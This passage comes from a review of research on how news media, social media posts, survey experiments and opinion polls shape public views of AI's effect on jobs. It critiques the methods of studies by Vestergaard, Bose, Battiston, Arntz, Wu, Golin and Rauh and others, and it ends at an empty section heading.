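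In the 2025 Danish study, Vestergaard and her colleagues, all trained journalists, searched Danish print media and the websites of two public broadcasters, DR and TV 2. They coded 1,189 articles and kept 498 about AI in Danish companies. They judged tone from the headline and subheading alone, and found 47 percent positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. Only 27 articles were mainly about companies that used little or no AI, and 78 percent of those were negative.

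However, some of the negative articles did not criticise AI. The researchers' examples of negative tone include a headline about the construction industry's costly failure to use robots, which presents robots as desirable. A regional paper's headline described companies in Zealand as "lagging behind" on AI. If most of the roughly 21 negative articles about limited use were similar, up to a fifth of all 107 negative articles were negative because firms used too little AI. Others were sceptical of AI, including one about a business owner who had rejected it.

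Tone depended heavily on the type of publication. In trade magazines, 54 percent of articles were positive and 11 percent were negative, while in national news media, 38 percent were positive and 34 percent were negative. National media also covered workers much more, with 21 percent of their articles in the category "Working life and employees". An employee who reads a national daily and a manager who reads a trade magazine could get quite different accounts of the same technology.

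The study has several limitations. At first, its three coders all agreed on tone in only a quarter of test articles. Agreement improved after they reduced the scale from five values to three. One coder works for the business daily Børsen, whose articles were in the sample. The coders did not record who was quoted, and they excluded press releases distributed by the news agency Ritzau. Excluding press releases is reasonable in a study of journalism, but it leaves out the companies' most direct route into the news.

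*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), a content analysis of The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, found that articles on generative AI discussed its social and economic impacts more often than its cultural or political ones. The newspapers also attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. This framing might make it easier for readers to see a layoff as an economic event rather than a manager's decision, but the study did not look at layoffs in particular.

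Newer work also suggests that coverage varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) identifies a cautionary bias in North American news narratives about AI compared with the rest of the world. *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis's study of the French national press, X and Facebook from 2012 to 2022, found that technology companies and the government had considerable influence, but that groups with other views were also present.

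### The reach of executives and critics on X

Executives can also bypass journalists by posting on social media. Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, asked whether optimistic posts about AI and work reach more people than posts about job loss. He collected them between 20 and 27 May 2026 and gave each a score:

score = likes + 2 × reposts + 1.5 × quotes

Bose calls the two sides "capital" and "labour". The capital accounts belong to ten executives, investors and AI researchers, including Sam Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The labour accounts mostly belong to journalists, analysts and critics of the technology industry, such as Kara Swisher and Cory Doctorow, rather than to laid-off workers. Only one belongs to someone he describes as an advocate for technology workers.

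| How Bose chose the posts | Posts | Average score of capital posts relative to labour posts |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for phrases | 392 | 1.09 times (no significant difference) |
| Named accounts | 96 | 3.12 times |
| Both methods, with additional posts | 763 | 4.18 times |
| Named accounts, adjusted for followers | 96 | 2.69 times |
| Reddit forums | 647 | 0.98 times (no significant difference) |

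Bose emphasises the adjusted figure of 2.69, because the capital accounts had on average 9.3 times as many followers. But he adjusted by dividing each score by the natural logarithm of the number of followers. The logarithm is about 15.7 for 6.75 million followers and 13.5 for 725,000, so a ninefold advantage in followers lowers the ratio by only about 14 percent. Dividing by the number of followers itself would give the labour posts about three times as much engagement per follower. That would overcorrect, since large accounts usually get less engagement per follower than small ones. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of correction. A regression that included the logarithm of followers left a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056).

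A more serious problem is that the main comparison is between the heads of Google and OpenAI and one journalist, so it mostly confirms that very famous people get more likes. The labour posts in the sample of 96 have an average of exactly 725,000 followers, the figure Bose lists for the technology journalist Trung Phan. Phan has the largest following of the ten, so the average can be that high only if every labour post came from that account. The capital average, 6,747,541, is exactly what 49 posts by Pichai and 12 by Altman would produce.

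The phrase search is more relevant to corporate narratives because it selected posts by their message, not their author. Bose compared posts containing phrases such as "AI will create jobs" with posts containing phrases such as "replaced by AI", and found no significant difference in engagement. He attributes this to spam, irony and news summaries, which a word search can't filter out. He may be right, but the result doesn't support the idea that reassurance spreads better than warning. On Reddit, he compared five forums about AI with five about work and layoffs, and engagement was also level.

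All these figures measure engagement, not agreement. In the sample of 96, capital posts received 23 times as many replies as labour posts, but some people reply to executives to argue with them.

### Why the results differ, and what they leave out about jobs

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers counted. In the articles that Zai and colleagues studied, software attributed 32.8 percent of the voices to politicians, about ten times the share found by manual coding. The software also found more negative positions than the human coders did, because it classified words by their usual tone without accounting for the surrounding argument. The two results could therefore support opposite claims about whether the press was sceptical of AI.

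The studies differ just as much in how they treat employment. None of the newspaper studies collected only articles about AI and jobs, and Anthis and colleagues deliberately did not limit theirs to a single area such as job automation.

| Study | Where employment appears |
|---|---|
| Cools and colleagues | In a "Work" topic that also includes start-ups and investment |
| Zai and colleagues | Within economic consequences, with job loss not counted separately |
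| Vicsek and colleagues | As one possible cost, fear of massive job losses |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | In a category for working life that also includes skills and the introduction of AI |
| Lee and Park | Economic impact is one of four broad areas |
| Bose | Posts selected by words related to AI or layoffs |

Cools and colleagues found that work was the leading topic, while Vicsek and colleagues found almost nothing about mass job loss. The results differ because the studies measured different things. Cools and colleagues included automation, covered the peak of 2016 and counted business news as work. The newer study, by Vicsek and colleagues, looked specifically for fear of mass job loss in a single quiet year. Researchers have not yet measured how newspapers treated the warnings and reassurances that AI executives gave in 2025 and 2026.

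*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) mainly tests AI systems that summarise evidence, and one demonstration compares four types of source on AI and jobs. All four described AI as both removing and creating jobs, but media coverage stressed immediate disruption over slower adjustment. If that holds more widely, the news amplifies warnings even where companies supply many of the sources. However, one demonstration is weak evidence for this.

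These studies also don't count how often journalists use the argument from history. Vicsek and colleagues come closest, but they treat comparisons of AI with electricity or fire as a sign of hype, because such comparisons make AI sound revolutionary. Electricity is also a standard example for people who say that jobs will come back, so a reader could take the same comparison both as reassurance about employment and as evidence that AI is enormously powerful. The newspapers that Magalhães and Smit studied compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, which suggest danger and offer no precedent for new jobs. To measure the argument from history, coders would have to record what each comparison was meant to prove, who made it, and whether the article mentioned people who lost out, such as the handloom weavers.

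Counting articles, however accurately, doesn't show how they affect readers. Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely adopt a frame unchanged, and that its effect depends on their education, values and experience of the subject. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that following AI news can produce both trust and fear at the same time. People also choose what they read. If subscribers to The Wall Street Journal like AI more than subscribers to The Washington Post, the newspapers may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen a newspaper that suited their views.

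## Experiments with reassuring messages about AI and jobs

Three teams have used survey experiments to study messages about technology and jobs. Participants in these experiments, unlike newspaper readers, can't choose which message they read. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested speeches by an invented politician. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) used a summary of an economic study. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave all its participants in China an alarming forecast and varied only how it presented the numbers.

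| Experiment | Core of the message | Supposed source | Reference to the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | AI will raise productivity and create jobs | A fictitious politician | None in the speech |
| Arntz and colleagues | Digital technology need not reduce employment | A named academic study | Data on robots from 17 countries |
| Wu and colleagues | AI will replace 58 percent of jobs by 2033 | None | None |

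None of the three teams tested a message comparing AI to the steam engine or the assembly line, and none attributed a message to an AI company or a named executive. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how public statements by Sam Altman or Jensen Huang affect people's views.

### A politician who promises new jobs

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. In the control group, which read no speech, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 percent expected it to increase them. Some 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it.

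Everyone else read one of three short speeches. In the optimistic one, the politician forecast that "productivity will increase and new jobs will be created", and that machines would take over routine tasks and leave people the creative ones. The politician also promised policies to promote AI, so that "misplaced fears" would not stop it. In the pessimistic speech, the politician forecast fewer and worse jobs, with the gains going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined both forecasts and both promises. Participants had to pick the two correct descriptions of the speech from a list of five before continuing, so they probably read it more closely than most people read the news.

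The table shows how each speech changed people's answers compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear effect |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

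The pessimistic speech changed demand for intervention more than twice as much as the optimistic one. The 2.6-point fall is also the least certain figure in the table. It comes from a regression that adjusts for age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but a simpler comparison of the two groups gives *p* = 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among the 10,877 people who said they had paid full attention, the fall was only 1.5 points, which Battiston and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

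Most of the effect came from the United States, where demand for intervention fell by 5.7 points and willingness to sign by 5.1. In Germany and Italy neither change was clearly different from zero. The Americans answered during the last weeks of a presidential campaign, which may have made them more responsive to a politician's speech or more tired of politicians.

Participants could also tick any number of nine specific policies, and readers of all three speeches ticked slightly more of those involving regulation, redistribution and education. Among attentive participants, the optimistic speech raised support for constraints on large technology companies by 2.4 points, an effect that an AI company would not want. In the full sample it also raised support for tax credits for innovation, by 3.3 points. One explanation is agenda-setting, since any speech about AI makes people think that something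 should be done. Because the optimistic speech reduced agreement that politicians should intervene but raised support for particular rules, polls could reach opposite conclusions about its effect on demand for regulation, depending on which question they asked.

Participants also wrote two arguments for or against intervention, which a language model sorted into eight categories. Five were negative about AI: job losses, security risks, harm to humanity, the need for regulation, and mistrust of AI companies. The other three were confidence in the technology, faith in markets, and mistrust of politicians. Among attentive participants, the optimistic speech made people 2.4 points less likely to mention job losses and 2.9 points more likely to give another argument against AI. Some may have shifted from jobs to other dangers, but the other negative arguments were counted together, and they include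 calls for regulation that need not mention a danger. The security category is also broad, covering both misinformation and the destruction of civilisation.

The optimistic speech's largest effect was an 8.3-point rise in pro-market arguments. Participants had just confirmed that the speech was about productivity and better jobs when the researchers asked them for arguments. Some probably repeated what they had read without having come to believe it, which may explain part of the rise.

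### What happened to the petitions

The three Change.org petitions matched the three speeches. In the control group, 17 percent chose the pessimistic petition, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Only the optimistic petition used the argument from history, forecasting new types of jobs without higher unemployment, "as has happened in the past". People who had read the optimistic speech were no more likely to choose it. There was no version of the petition without the historical argument, so this result does not show that the argument fails to persuade. In a later survey, even people who had chosen the optimistic petition expected the others to attract more signatures, and they may have seen little point in supporting a petition they expected to be less popular.

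About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or 2.8 percent, signed on the website, roughly one for every fifteen who had said they would. If that ratio held for the people discouraged by the optimistic speech, a three-point fall in willingness would mean about two fewer signatures per thousand readers. Of the actual signatures, 52 percent went to the balanced petition, 36 percent to the pessimistic one and 12 percent to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not link individual signatures to the speeches.

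They conclude that exposure to the speeches reduced polarisation, which they measure as:

polarisation = 4 × share of optimists × share of pessimists

The index is 1 when the public splits evenly into two camps and 0 when either camp is empty. Among participants who expressed a view before the speeches, about 16 percent were optimists and 52 percent pessimists, which gives 0.33. For the real signatures, it is 4 × 0.12 × 0.36, or 0.17. But the index would also be 0 if everyone were a pessimist, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that people have moved towards the middle. It also leaves out people who chose not to sign anything, and there were more of them after the optimistic and balanced speeches.

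Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, which could have overwhelmed the memory of a three-paragraph speech. The follow-up was also too small to show whether the reassurance had lasted. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about five percentage points, so the reassuring speech's 2.6-point effect could have lasted in full without being detected. The pessimistic speech's 6.7-point effect would probably have been detected, so there is better evidence that the warning faded than that the reassurance did.

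### A study that found no overall job losses

Arntz and colleagues ran their survey in February and March 2019, well before ChatGPT's release. Their 5,147 participants in the United States and Germany were aged 18 to 55 and either had a job or were looking for one. More than half of those who received no information expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected it to lower unemployment.

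One group then read that using the latest digital technologies "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make firms more competitive and so lead them to employ more people. The text cited a 2018 study by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, with its full reference, and reported that hours worked had stayed the same as the use of digital technologies grew. A second group instead read that the same study had found that more qualified workers displaced less qualified ones.

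The first text comes closest in these experiments to testing the argument from history. It describes what happened when firms adopted one technology and leaves readers to draw conclusions about the next. But it covers recent, measured effects, and its wording, "not necessarily", is much weaker than Gina Raimondo's description of every general-purpose technology as good for employment. The text also generalizes slightly beyond its evidence, since Graetz and Michaels studied industrial robots, not digital technology in general.

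Concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone in the middle of the control group to about the 44th percentile of concern. The drop is about as large as the difference in the United States between people who trust the government and otherwise similar people who do not. Concern about machines replacing people fell by a similar amount, but participants did not become significantly less worried about their own jobs or about the prospects of unskilled workers. The second text had little effect, probably because people already believed it.

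The effect on unemployment concerns came from people who had been neutral or pessimistic about the future value of human work. Optimists, who already agreed with the text, became keener on digitalisation. On average, demand for policy did not change, but across 15 questions on redistribution, poverty, unemployment support and training, optimists wanted less government action after reading the text, neutral participants wanted somewhat more, and pessimists' views did not change.

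Arntz and colleagues tentatively suggest that reassurance increased the neutral group's demand for policy by making the problem seem manageable. Someone who expects machines to make most people unemployable may see government programmes as hopeless, but may find retraining and income support worthwhile after learning that the damage will probably be limited. This is plausible, but the neutral group also became slightly, though not significantly, more concerned about inequality, which could explain the change too.

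To measure behaviour, the researchers entered participants in a lottery for $1,000 (or €1,000 in Germany) and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize to donate to charities that support digital education, food banks or children from poor families. The reassuring text did not significantly change these donations. It also had no significant average effect on participants' willingness to retrain, change occupation or accept lower pay.

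In both experiments, reassurance mainly reduced concern among pessimists, and its effects tended to be larger in the United States. The results on policy differed. Pessimists accounted for the whole fall in demand for intervention in Battiston and colleagues' data, but did not change their policy demands at all in the 2019 survey. The invented politician, however, argued for a policy as well as making a forecast, and dismissed fears that might hinder it. The scientific text left readers to work out for themselves what governments should do.

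Four weeks later, about three-quarters of the American participants answered a second survey. Concern had not risen again among those who had read the first text. However, the researchers could not tell whether the effect had lasted, possibly because the control group had also received information about automation in the meantime.

### The same forecast with and without percentages

In the seven Chinese experiments, with 1,907 participants in total, nearly every participant read that AI would replace 58 percent of human jobs by 2033, which is not reassurance in the usual sense. The researchers invented this figure to fall between published estimates for the United States and China. Some participants then read a list of industries that would lose these jobs, such as logistics, manufacturing and education. Others read the same list with a percentage for each industry, mostly between 7 and 9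 percent. Because the total was the same, the two versions are close to an equivalence frame, like Kahneman and Tversky's two descriptions of the same disease programme.

Participants who saw percentages felt less threatened by AI. In the second experiment, they scored an average of 4.27 on a seven-point threat scale, compared with 4.86 for those who saw only the industries. That difference is about 0.43 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of Arntz and colleagues' scientific text, though the two studies measure different things. In the fourth experiment, the percentage group saw a slightly worse forecast, 59 percent instead of 58, but still judged large-scale job loss less likely, rating it 56.8 out of 100, compared with 62.0 for the other group.

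Wu and colleagues attribute this to people adding up a list of industries, which looks like accumulating evidence, but averaging percentages, which draw attention to several small numbers. The effect appeared mainly in people who are comfortable with ambiguity, whom the researchers expected to process the details more thoroughly.

Another possible explanation is the wording, at least in the English translation. The text in the third experiment attributed 28 percent of the replaced positions to the service industry and 30 percent to all other industries. The researchers meant shares of all jobs, but read literally, the two figures should add up to 100 percent. A participant who noticed that 42 percent of the losses were missing could reasonably have trusted the forecast less out of scepticism, rather than because of an error in averaging.

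The change in presentation also affected support for AI research and career advice. In the sixth experiment, support for AI research averaged 5.25 out of 7 in the percentage group and 4.68 in the other group. In the seventh, participants advised an imaginary friend on a career. Those who had seen percentages were more willing to recommend jobs highly exposed to AI, such as selling insurance, and less willing to recommend jobs with low exposure, such as fitness training. Their sense of threat did not explain this advice. The threat scale also included statements about human safety, so it measures more than worry about employment.

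Every participant read a forecast before answering the questions, so the experiments can't show whether either version made people calmer than they were before. They do suggest that company research could reassure people unintentionally. A chart that splits a large forecast into small percentages for each occupation may look less alarming than a headline listing the same occupations.

### How reassurance can reduce action without changing expectations much

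The experiments measured different outcomes, and the results do not line up neatly.

| Message | Expectations about jobs | Worry | Policy demand | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic speech | No clear change in expected risk to own job | Fewer people mentioned job losses | Slightly lower in general, but higher for some policies | Fewer people willing to sign a petition |
| Scientific text | Fewer expected unemployment to rise | No clear change about own job | No average change | No change in donations |
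| Percentages for each industry | Large-scale job loss seemed less likely | Lower sense of threat | More support for AI research | Hypothetical career advice only |

Battiston and colleagues asked people only before the speeches what AI would do to the total number of jobs, so they could not measure whether the speeches changed that expectation. Afterwards, they asked for only one forecast, people's estimate of their own chance of losing their job to technology within five years. This did not differ significantly between the groups. So the optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign without clearly changing how people saw their own prospects.

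A small change in worry may be enough to explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worry about AI and jobs averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that people sign a petition if their worry is above 62.5. About 45 percent would then sign, as in the control group. If a speech lowered everyone's worry by 1.5 points, about 3 percent of people would drop below the threshold, which matches the observed fall. Hardly anyone would notice a 1.5-point change in their own worry, but the campaign would lose one in fifteen of its signers.

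Lower worry can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced speech reduced willingness to sign by 3.5 points while raising demand for intervention by 4. Doubt would explain both results, since someone who has just read good reasons to promote AI and good reasons to restrain it may want the government to act, yet hesitate to put their name to a particular public demand. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion before the experiment, which fits this explanation. A company that wanted to avoid regulation might therefore gain as much from making the issue look complicated as from making it look harmless.

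The politician's promise is another possible cause. In all three speeches, the speaker promised to act, and people who believe a politician will deal with a problem have less reason to campaign about it. This might be why the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points without making people, on average, more willing to sign. Nobody read a forecast without a promise, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

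People over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic speech raised the share of them choosing the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Most of them no longer had a job to lose, so they were probably worried about society as a whole rather than themselves. However, Battiston and colleagues compared many subgroups, which makes it more likely that a large difference like this one arose by chance.

Worry about jobs also seems unusually likely to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise, and human extinction had the least in every demographic group. If so, reassuring people about jobs weakens one of the best recruiting messages for those who want AI regulated, whatever their main concern. But the petitions on Change.org showed that a message that does well in a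 test does not necessarily produce signatures.

Liking AI more does not always reduce policy demand either. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, found that people who had used generative AI viewed it more favourably and did not feel more at risk, yet gave more support to progressive social policy. These participants had used AI rather than read a reassurance about it, but the result fits the neutral participants in Arntz and colleagues' survey, whose worry about unemployment fell while their demand for support rose. Similarly, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) found that people warned that powerful AI might arrive soon became slightly more anxious but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

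### From politicians and scientists to companies

An AI company would probably find it harder to reassure people than the economists did. Of the participants who read one of Arntz and colleagues' texts and later assessed it, 87 percent found it trustworthy. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that in Anthropic's own survey, 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. People who don't trust AI companies to make decisions might still believe their forecasts, for example by accepting that Altman knows what his models can do while doubting that he should regulate them. But they can discount a reassurance about jobs if they notice that it also serves the company's interests.

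Companies can avoid some of this distrust when a journalist or an economist passes on their message. The scientific text is the better comparison for such messages. The politician is a closer comparison for a television interview with an executive, although the invented politician had no party, political record or company shares.

Politicians and executives can also promise different things. A politician can offer laws and public spending, as the fictional politician did. A chief executive can't credibly promise either, but can tell employees that the company won't replace them with software. That promise gives employees real information about their prospects, so it could reduce egotropic concern (worry about their own situation), which neither the speeches nor the scientific text clearly did.

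The surveys are also getting old. Arntz and colleagues collected their answers in 2019 and Battiston and colleagues in 2024, while Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that worry about job loss was still rising in June 2026. People who have since watched colleagues use AI, or applied for jobs in exposed occupations, can weigh a reassuring speech against their own experience. In 2024, 29 percent of participants expressed no clear opinion about AI and work. If fewer people are undecided now, reassurance could discourage fewer of them from signing.

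In the missing experiment, researchers would give several groups the same reassurance, attributed to a named chief executive, an economist, a politician or nobody. Half of each group would also read that earlier technologies had created new jobs. All participants would then forecast total employment and say what they wanted governments to do.

Such an experiment would be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 2.6 percentage points, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, nearly twice as many as Battiston and colleagues had. If an executive's reassurance had half the effect of a politician's, detecting the difference would take about 21,000 people in each group.

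## Experiments with warnings, and why public worry has grown

Jeff Bezos attributes public fear of AI to clever people who keep predicting disaster, which assumes that warnings sway the public. Researchers have tested warnings more often than reassurances, and most studies found that a single warning makes people slightly more worried but hardly changes what they want from government. Yet Americans have become much gloomier about AI and jobs over the same years.

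### Forecasts with a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether warnings about AI are more effective when the predicted date is closer. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 American adults at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and that it could replace people in jobs such as software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. The fourth group read no forecast.

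Together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nearer dates did not generally raise concern further, and the forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, UC Merced reports, perhaps because readers found it more believable than a date two years away.

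If that explanation is right, urgent forecasts make a speaker less credible, which matters for someone like Dario Amodei, whose May 2025 forecast covered a period beginning only a year later. But Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found the forecasts. With about 610 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. The economists' reassuring text had an effect of roughly that size in 2019, so Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a small effect of the date.

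### Threats to other people's jobs and to one's own

In August and September 2022, Ladreit gave 2,977 Americans a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce (*Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, 2022). Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others were given no reason for the layoffs. The machine version made people more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupation. On average, it did not change their support for retraining, financial help, taxes on firms or regulation. Because both groups read about layoffs, the experiment measured only the effect of blaming machines for them. When no cause was given, about three-quarters of people already supported retraining and financial help, which left little room for an increase.

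People who read about machines were also more likely to think the firm was justified. The public may forgive a layoff more readily if technology seems to have caused it, which gives companies a reason for AI washing besides impressing investors. Ladreit's article was about factory machines, though, and people may judge a chatbot that replaces office staff differently.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers how likely they themselves were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35 percent. They then showed randomly chosen participants the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in 2020. This was bad news for participants who had expected a lower figure and good news for those who had expected a higher one.

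People who received bad news wanted higher income taxes and a larger basic income, and were more likely to say they would join a union, but they were no more willing to retrain or change occupation. Being told that their risk was 50 to 100 points above their own estimate raised the tax rate workers preferred by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted. Gaps that large must have been rare, because even workers in food preparation and transport, who were among the most worried, put their risk at just under one half on average.

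The experiment also shows that correlations can mislead here. In the control group, workers who saw no risk to their jobs favoured an average income tax below 15 percent, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted about a third. That gap is more than four times the effect of even a very large surprise. Much of it probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident workers, but some may arise because seeing a number on a screen only partly changes people's beliefs.

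Golin and Rauh found that support for government-funded retraining rose among people who received bad news and fell among those who received good news. If the two groups were equally large, these changes could cancel out in the average, which may explain why some other researchers found no effect. Ladreit describes an earlier experiment in which Zhang told people their chances of losing their jobs to automation. This changed their views of the threat to American jobs but not their policy preferences.

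The results in Jeffrey's (2021) *Automation and the future of work* are harder to reconcile with this. In an experiment with 2,500 UK residents, support for redistribution stayed the same or fell as people felt more vulnerable to automation. It rose when they also encountered rhetoric that led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair, especially among the more educated. This is consistent with Ladreit's finding that participants did not consider automation particularly unfair to workers.

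Fairness may also explain why the invented politician's pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention when Menon and Zhang's forecasts changed nothing. The speech blamed "tech tycoons" for taking the gains, whereas the forecasts only gave a date. In Entman's terms, the speech included a moral judgement and a suggested remedy. AI executives seldom blame anyone in their warnings. Amodei's remark that job loss might be intrinsic to the technology presents it as no one's fault, so it may worry people without making them angry at his industry. He does propose remedies, including taxes and income support.

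Warnings may also increase support for slowing technological change. Haslberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risk had this effect but did not increase support for compensating workers. An AI company has more to fear from a slowdown than from a larger welfare state. However, Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation and found no change in support.

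### Warnings to managers

The largest effects come from managers, who have the power to act. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and a control gave neutral facts about AI companies.

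The displacement video lowered managers' plans to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with one in two in the control group. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already believed its message. Before watching anything, more than 70 percent felt positive about AI and only 13 percent expected it mainly to displace workers.

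These managers wanted less AI after hearing that it replaces people, which counts against Rainer Rehak's view that fear of mass unemployment helps to sell AI to employers. But most of them were not chief executives, and a chief executive who answers to investors may find the same evidence attractive. Merritt and colleagues also measured intentions shortly after the video, not purchases.

Managers who watched the displacement video also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was larger among those who had expected to hire, and the changes in belief that the researchers had measured did not explain it. If managers react this way outside experiments, warnings about AI could slow hiring even where AI does none of the work, and a forecast of fewer entry-level jobs could be partly self-fulfilling.

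### How much worry has grown

The share of Americans who think AI is likely to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollsters interviewed 1,397 adults, for a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13 to 7 percent.

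Pew Research Center asks about the next 20 years and found a smaller increase over two years. Gallup asks workers whether they worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete. The share who do stayed between 13 and 17 percent until 2021 and reached 22 percent in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. In September, Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share was 27 percent in the latest poll, up seven points in a year.

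| Percentage who say so | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | | | 56 | 70 |
| AI will mean fewer US jobs within 20 years (Pew Research Center) | | 64 | | 71 |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac University) | 24 | | 21 | 30 |
| Workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete (Saad) | 22 | | 20 | 27 |

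In both series, workers' fear for their own jobs was lower in 2025 than in 2023, so it grew seven to nine points in the last year but only five or six over three years. The well-known jump from 56 to 70 percent may also start from a low point, since Pew's figure was already 64 percent in 2024, though the two questions differ. Worry has clearly grown, but less steeply than the one-year comparison implies.

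Not every kind of concern has kept growing. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, in its first survey after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. In Quinnipiac's polls, however, the share who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent in a year.

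Far more people worry about jobs in general than about their own. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that 42 percent of 1,500 American workers surveyed saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, while 24 percent saw a direct threat to their own careers. This gap existed before ChatGPT. In a 2019 survey by Arntz and colleagues, most people feared for employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

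EIG calls this a "vibes gap", meaning that people rate their own situation more favourably than the economy. Some of them probably are too optimistic, but the two answers are compatible. If AI removed one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. Quinnipiac asked whether job opportunities would decrease, not by how much.

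The share of people who worry about their own jobs also depends on the question's wording and on who answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from February and March, found that 28 percent of adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but 30 percent said they were not working. Among people with a job, about 40 percent were worried. That is well above Quinnipiac's 30 percent, probably in part because losing some hours is more likely than having one's job become obsolete.

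In a Blue Rose Research poll of 2,716 people, 79 percent were worried that AI will leave young people entering the workforce with fewer opportunities, according to torre.news' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis*. This worry falls between concern for oneself (egotropic) and concern for society (sociotropic), since many of the people who hold it have children or grandchildren looking for work.

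### After executives softened their tone

The polls show no sign that worry eased after many executives became more optimistic in mid-2026, as it should have if their warnings had caused it. Pew interviewed people from 22 to 28 June, about a month after Sam Altman's remarks in Sydney. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* described job replacement as the main fear even as technology leaders tried to calm it. Gallup's higher figure followed in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll taken later that month.

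In October, more than 7,300 adults answered the first monthly survey for an index by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, subtracted negative from positive answers and reported a score of +10 for the statement that AI will speed up economic growth and −30.4 for the statement that it will create more jobs. He interprets the difference as one between collective and individual effects, but the number of jobs is also a collective effect. People seem to expect growth that will not benefit them through work, much as in Amodei's scenario of a booming economy with a fifth of people unemployed.

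These polls make a large fall in worry very unlikely. They can't rule out a small one, because no pollster asked the same question both shortly before and several months after the change of tone. Gallup's annual comparison, for example, covers many months of warnings and only a few of reassurance, so worry could have peaked in May 2026 and fallen slightly by September without the poll showing it.

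The test of Bezos's explanation is also imperfect because the warnings continued. Amodei stressed lasting job loss again in June, and employers kept attributing layoffs to AI. Someone who heard Altman's reassurance in May probably also heard about these layoffs.

### Repeated warnings and a weak job market for the young

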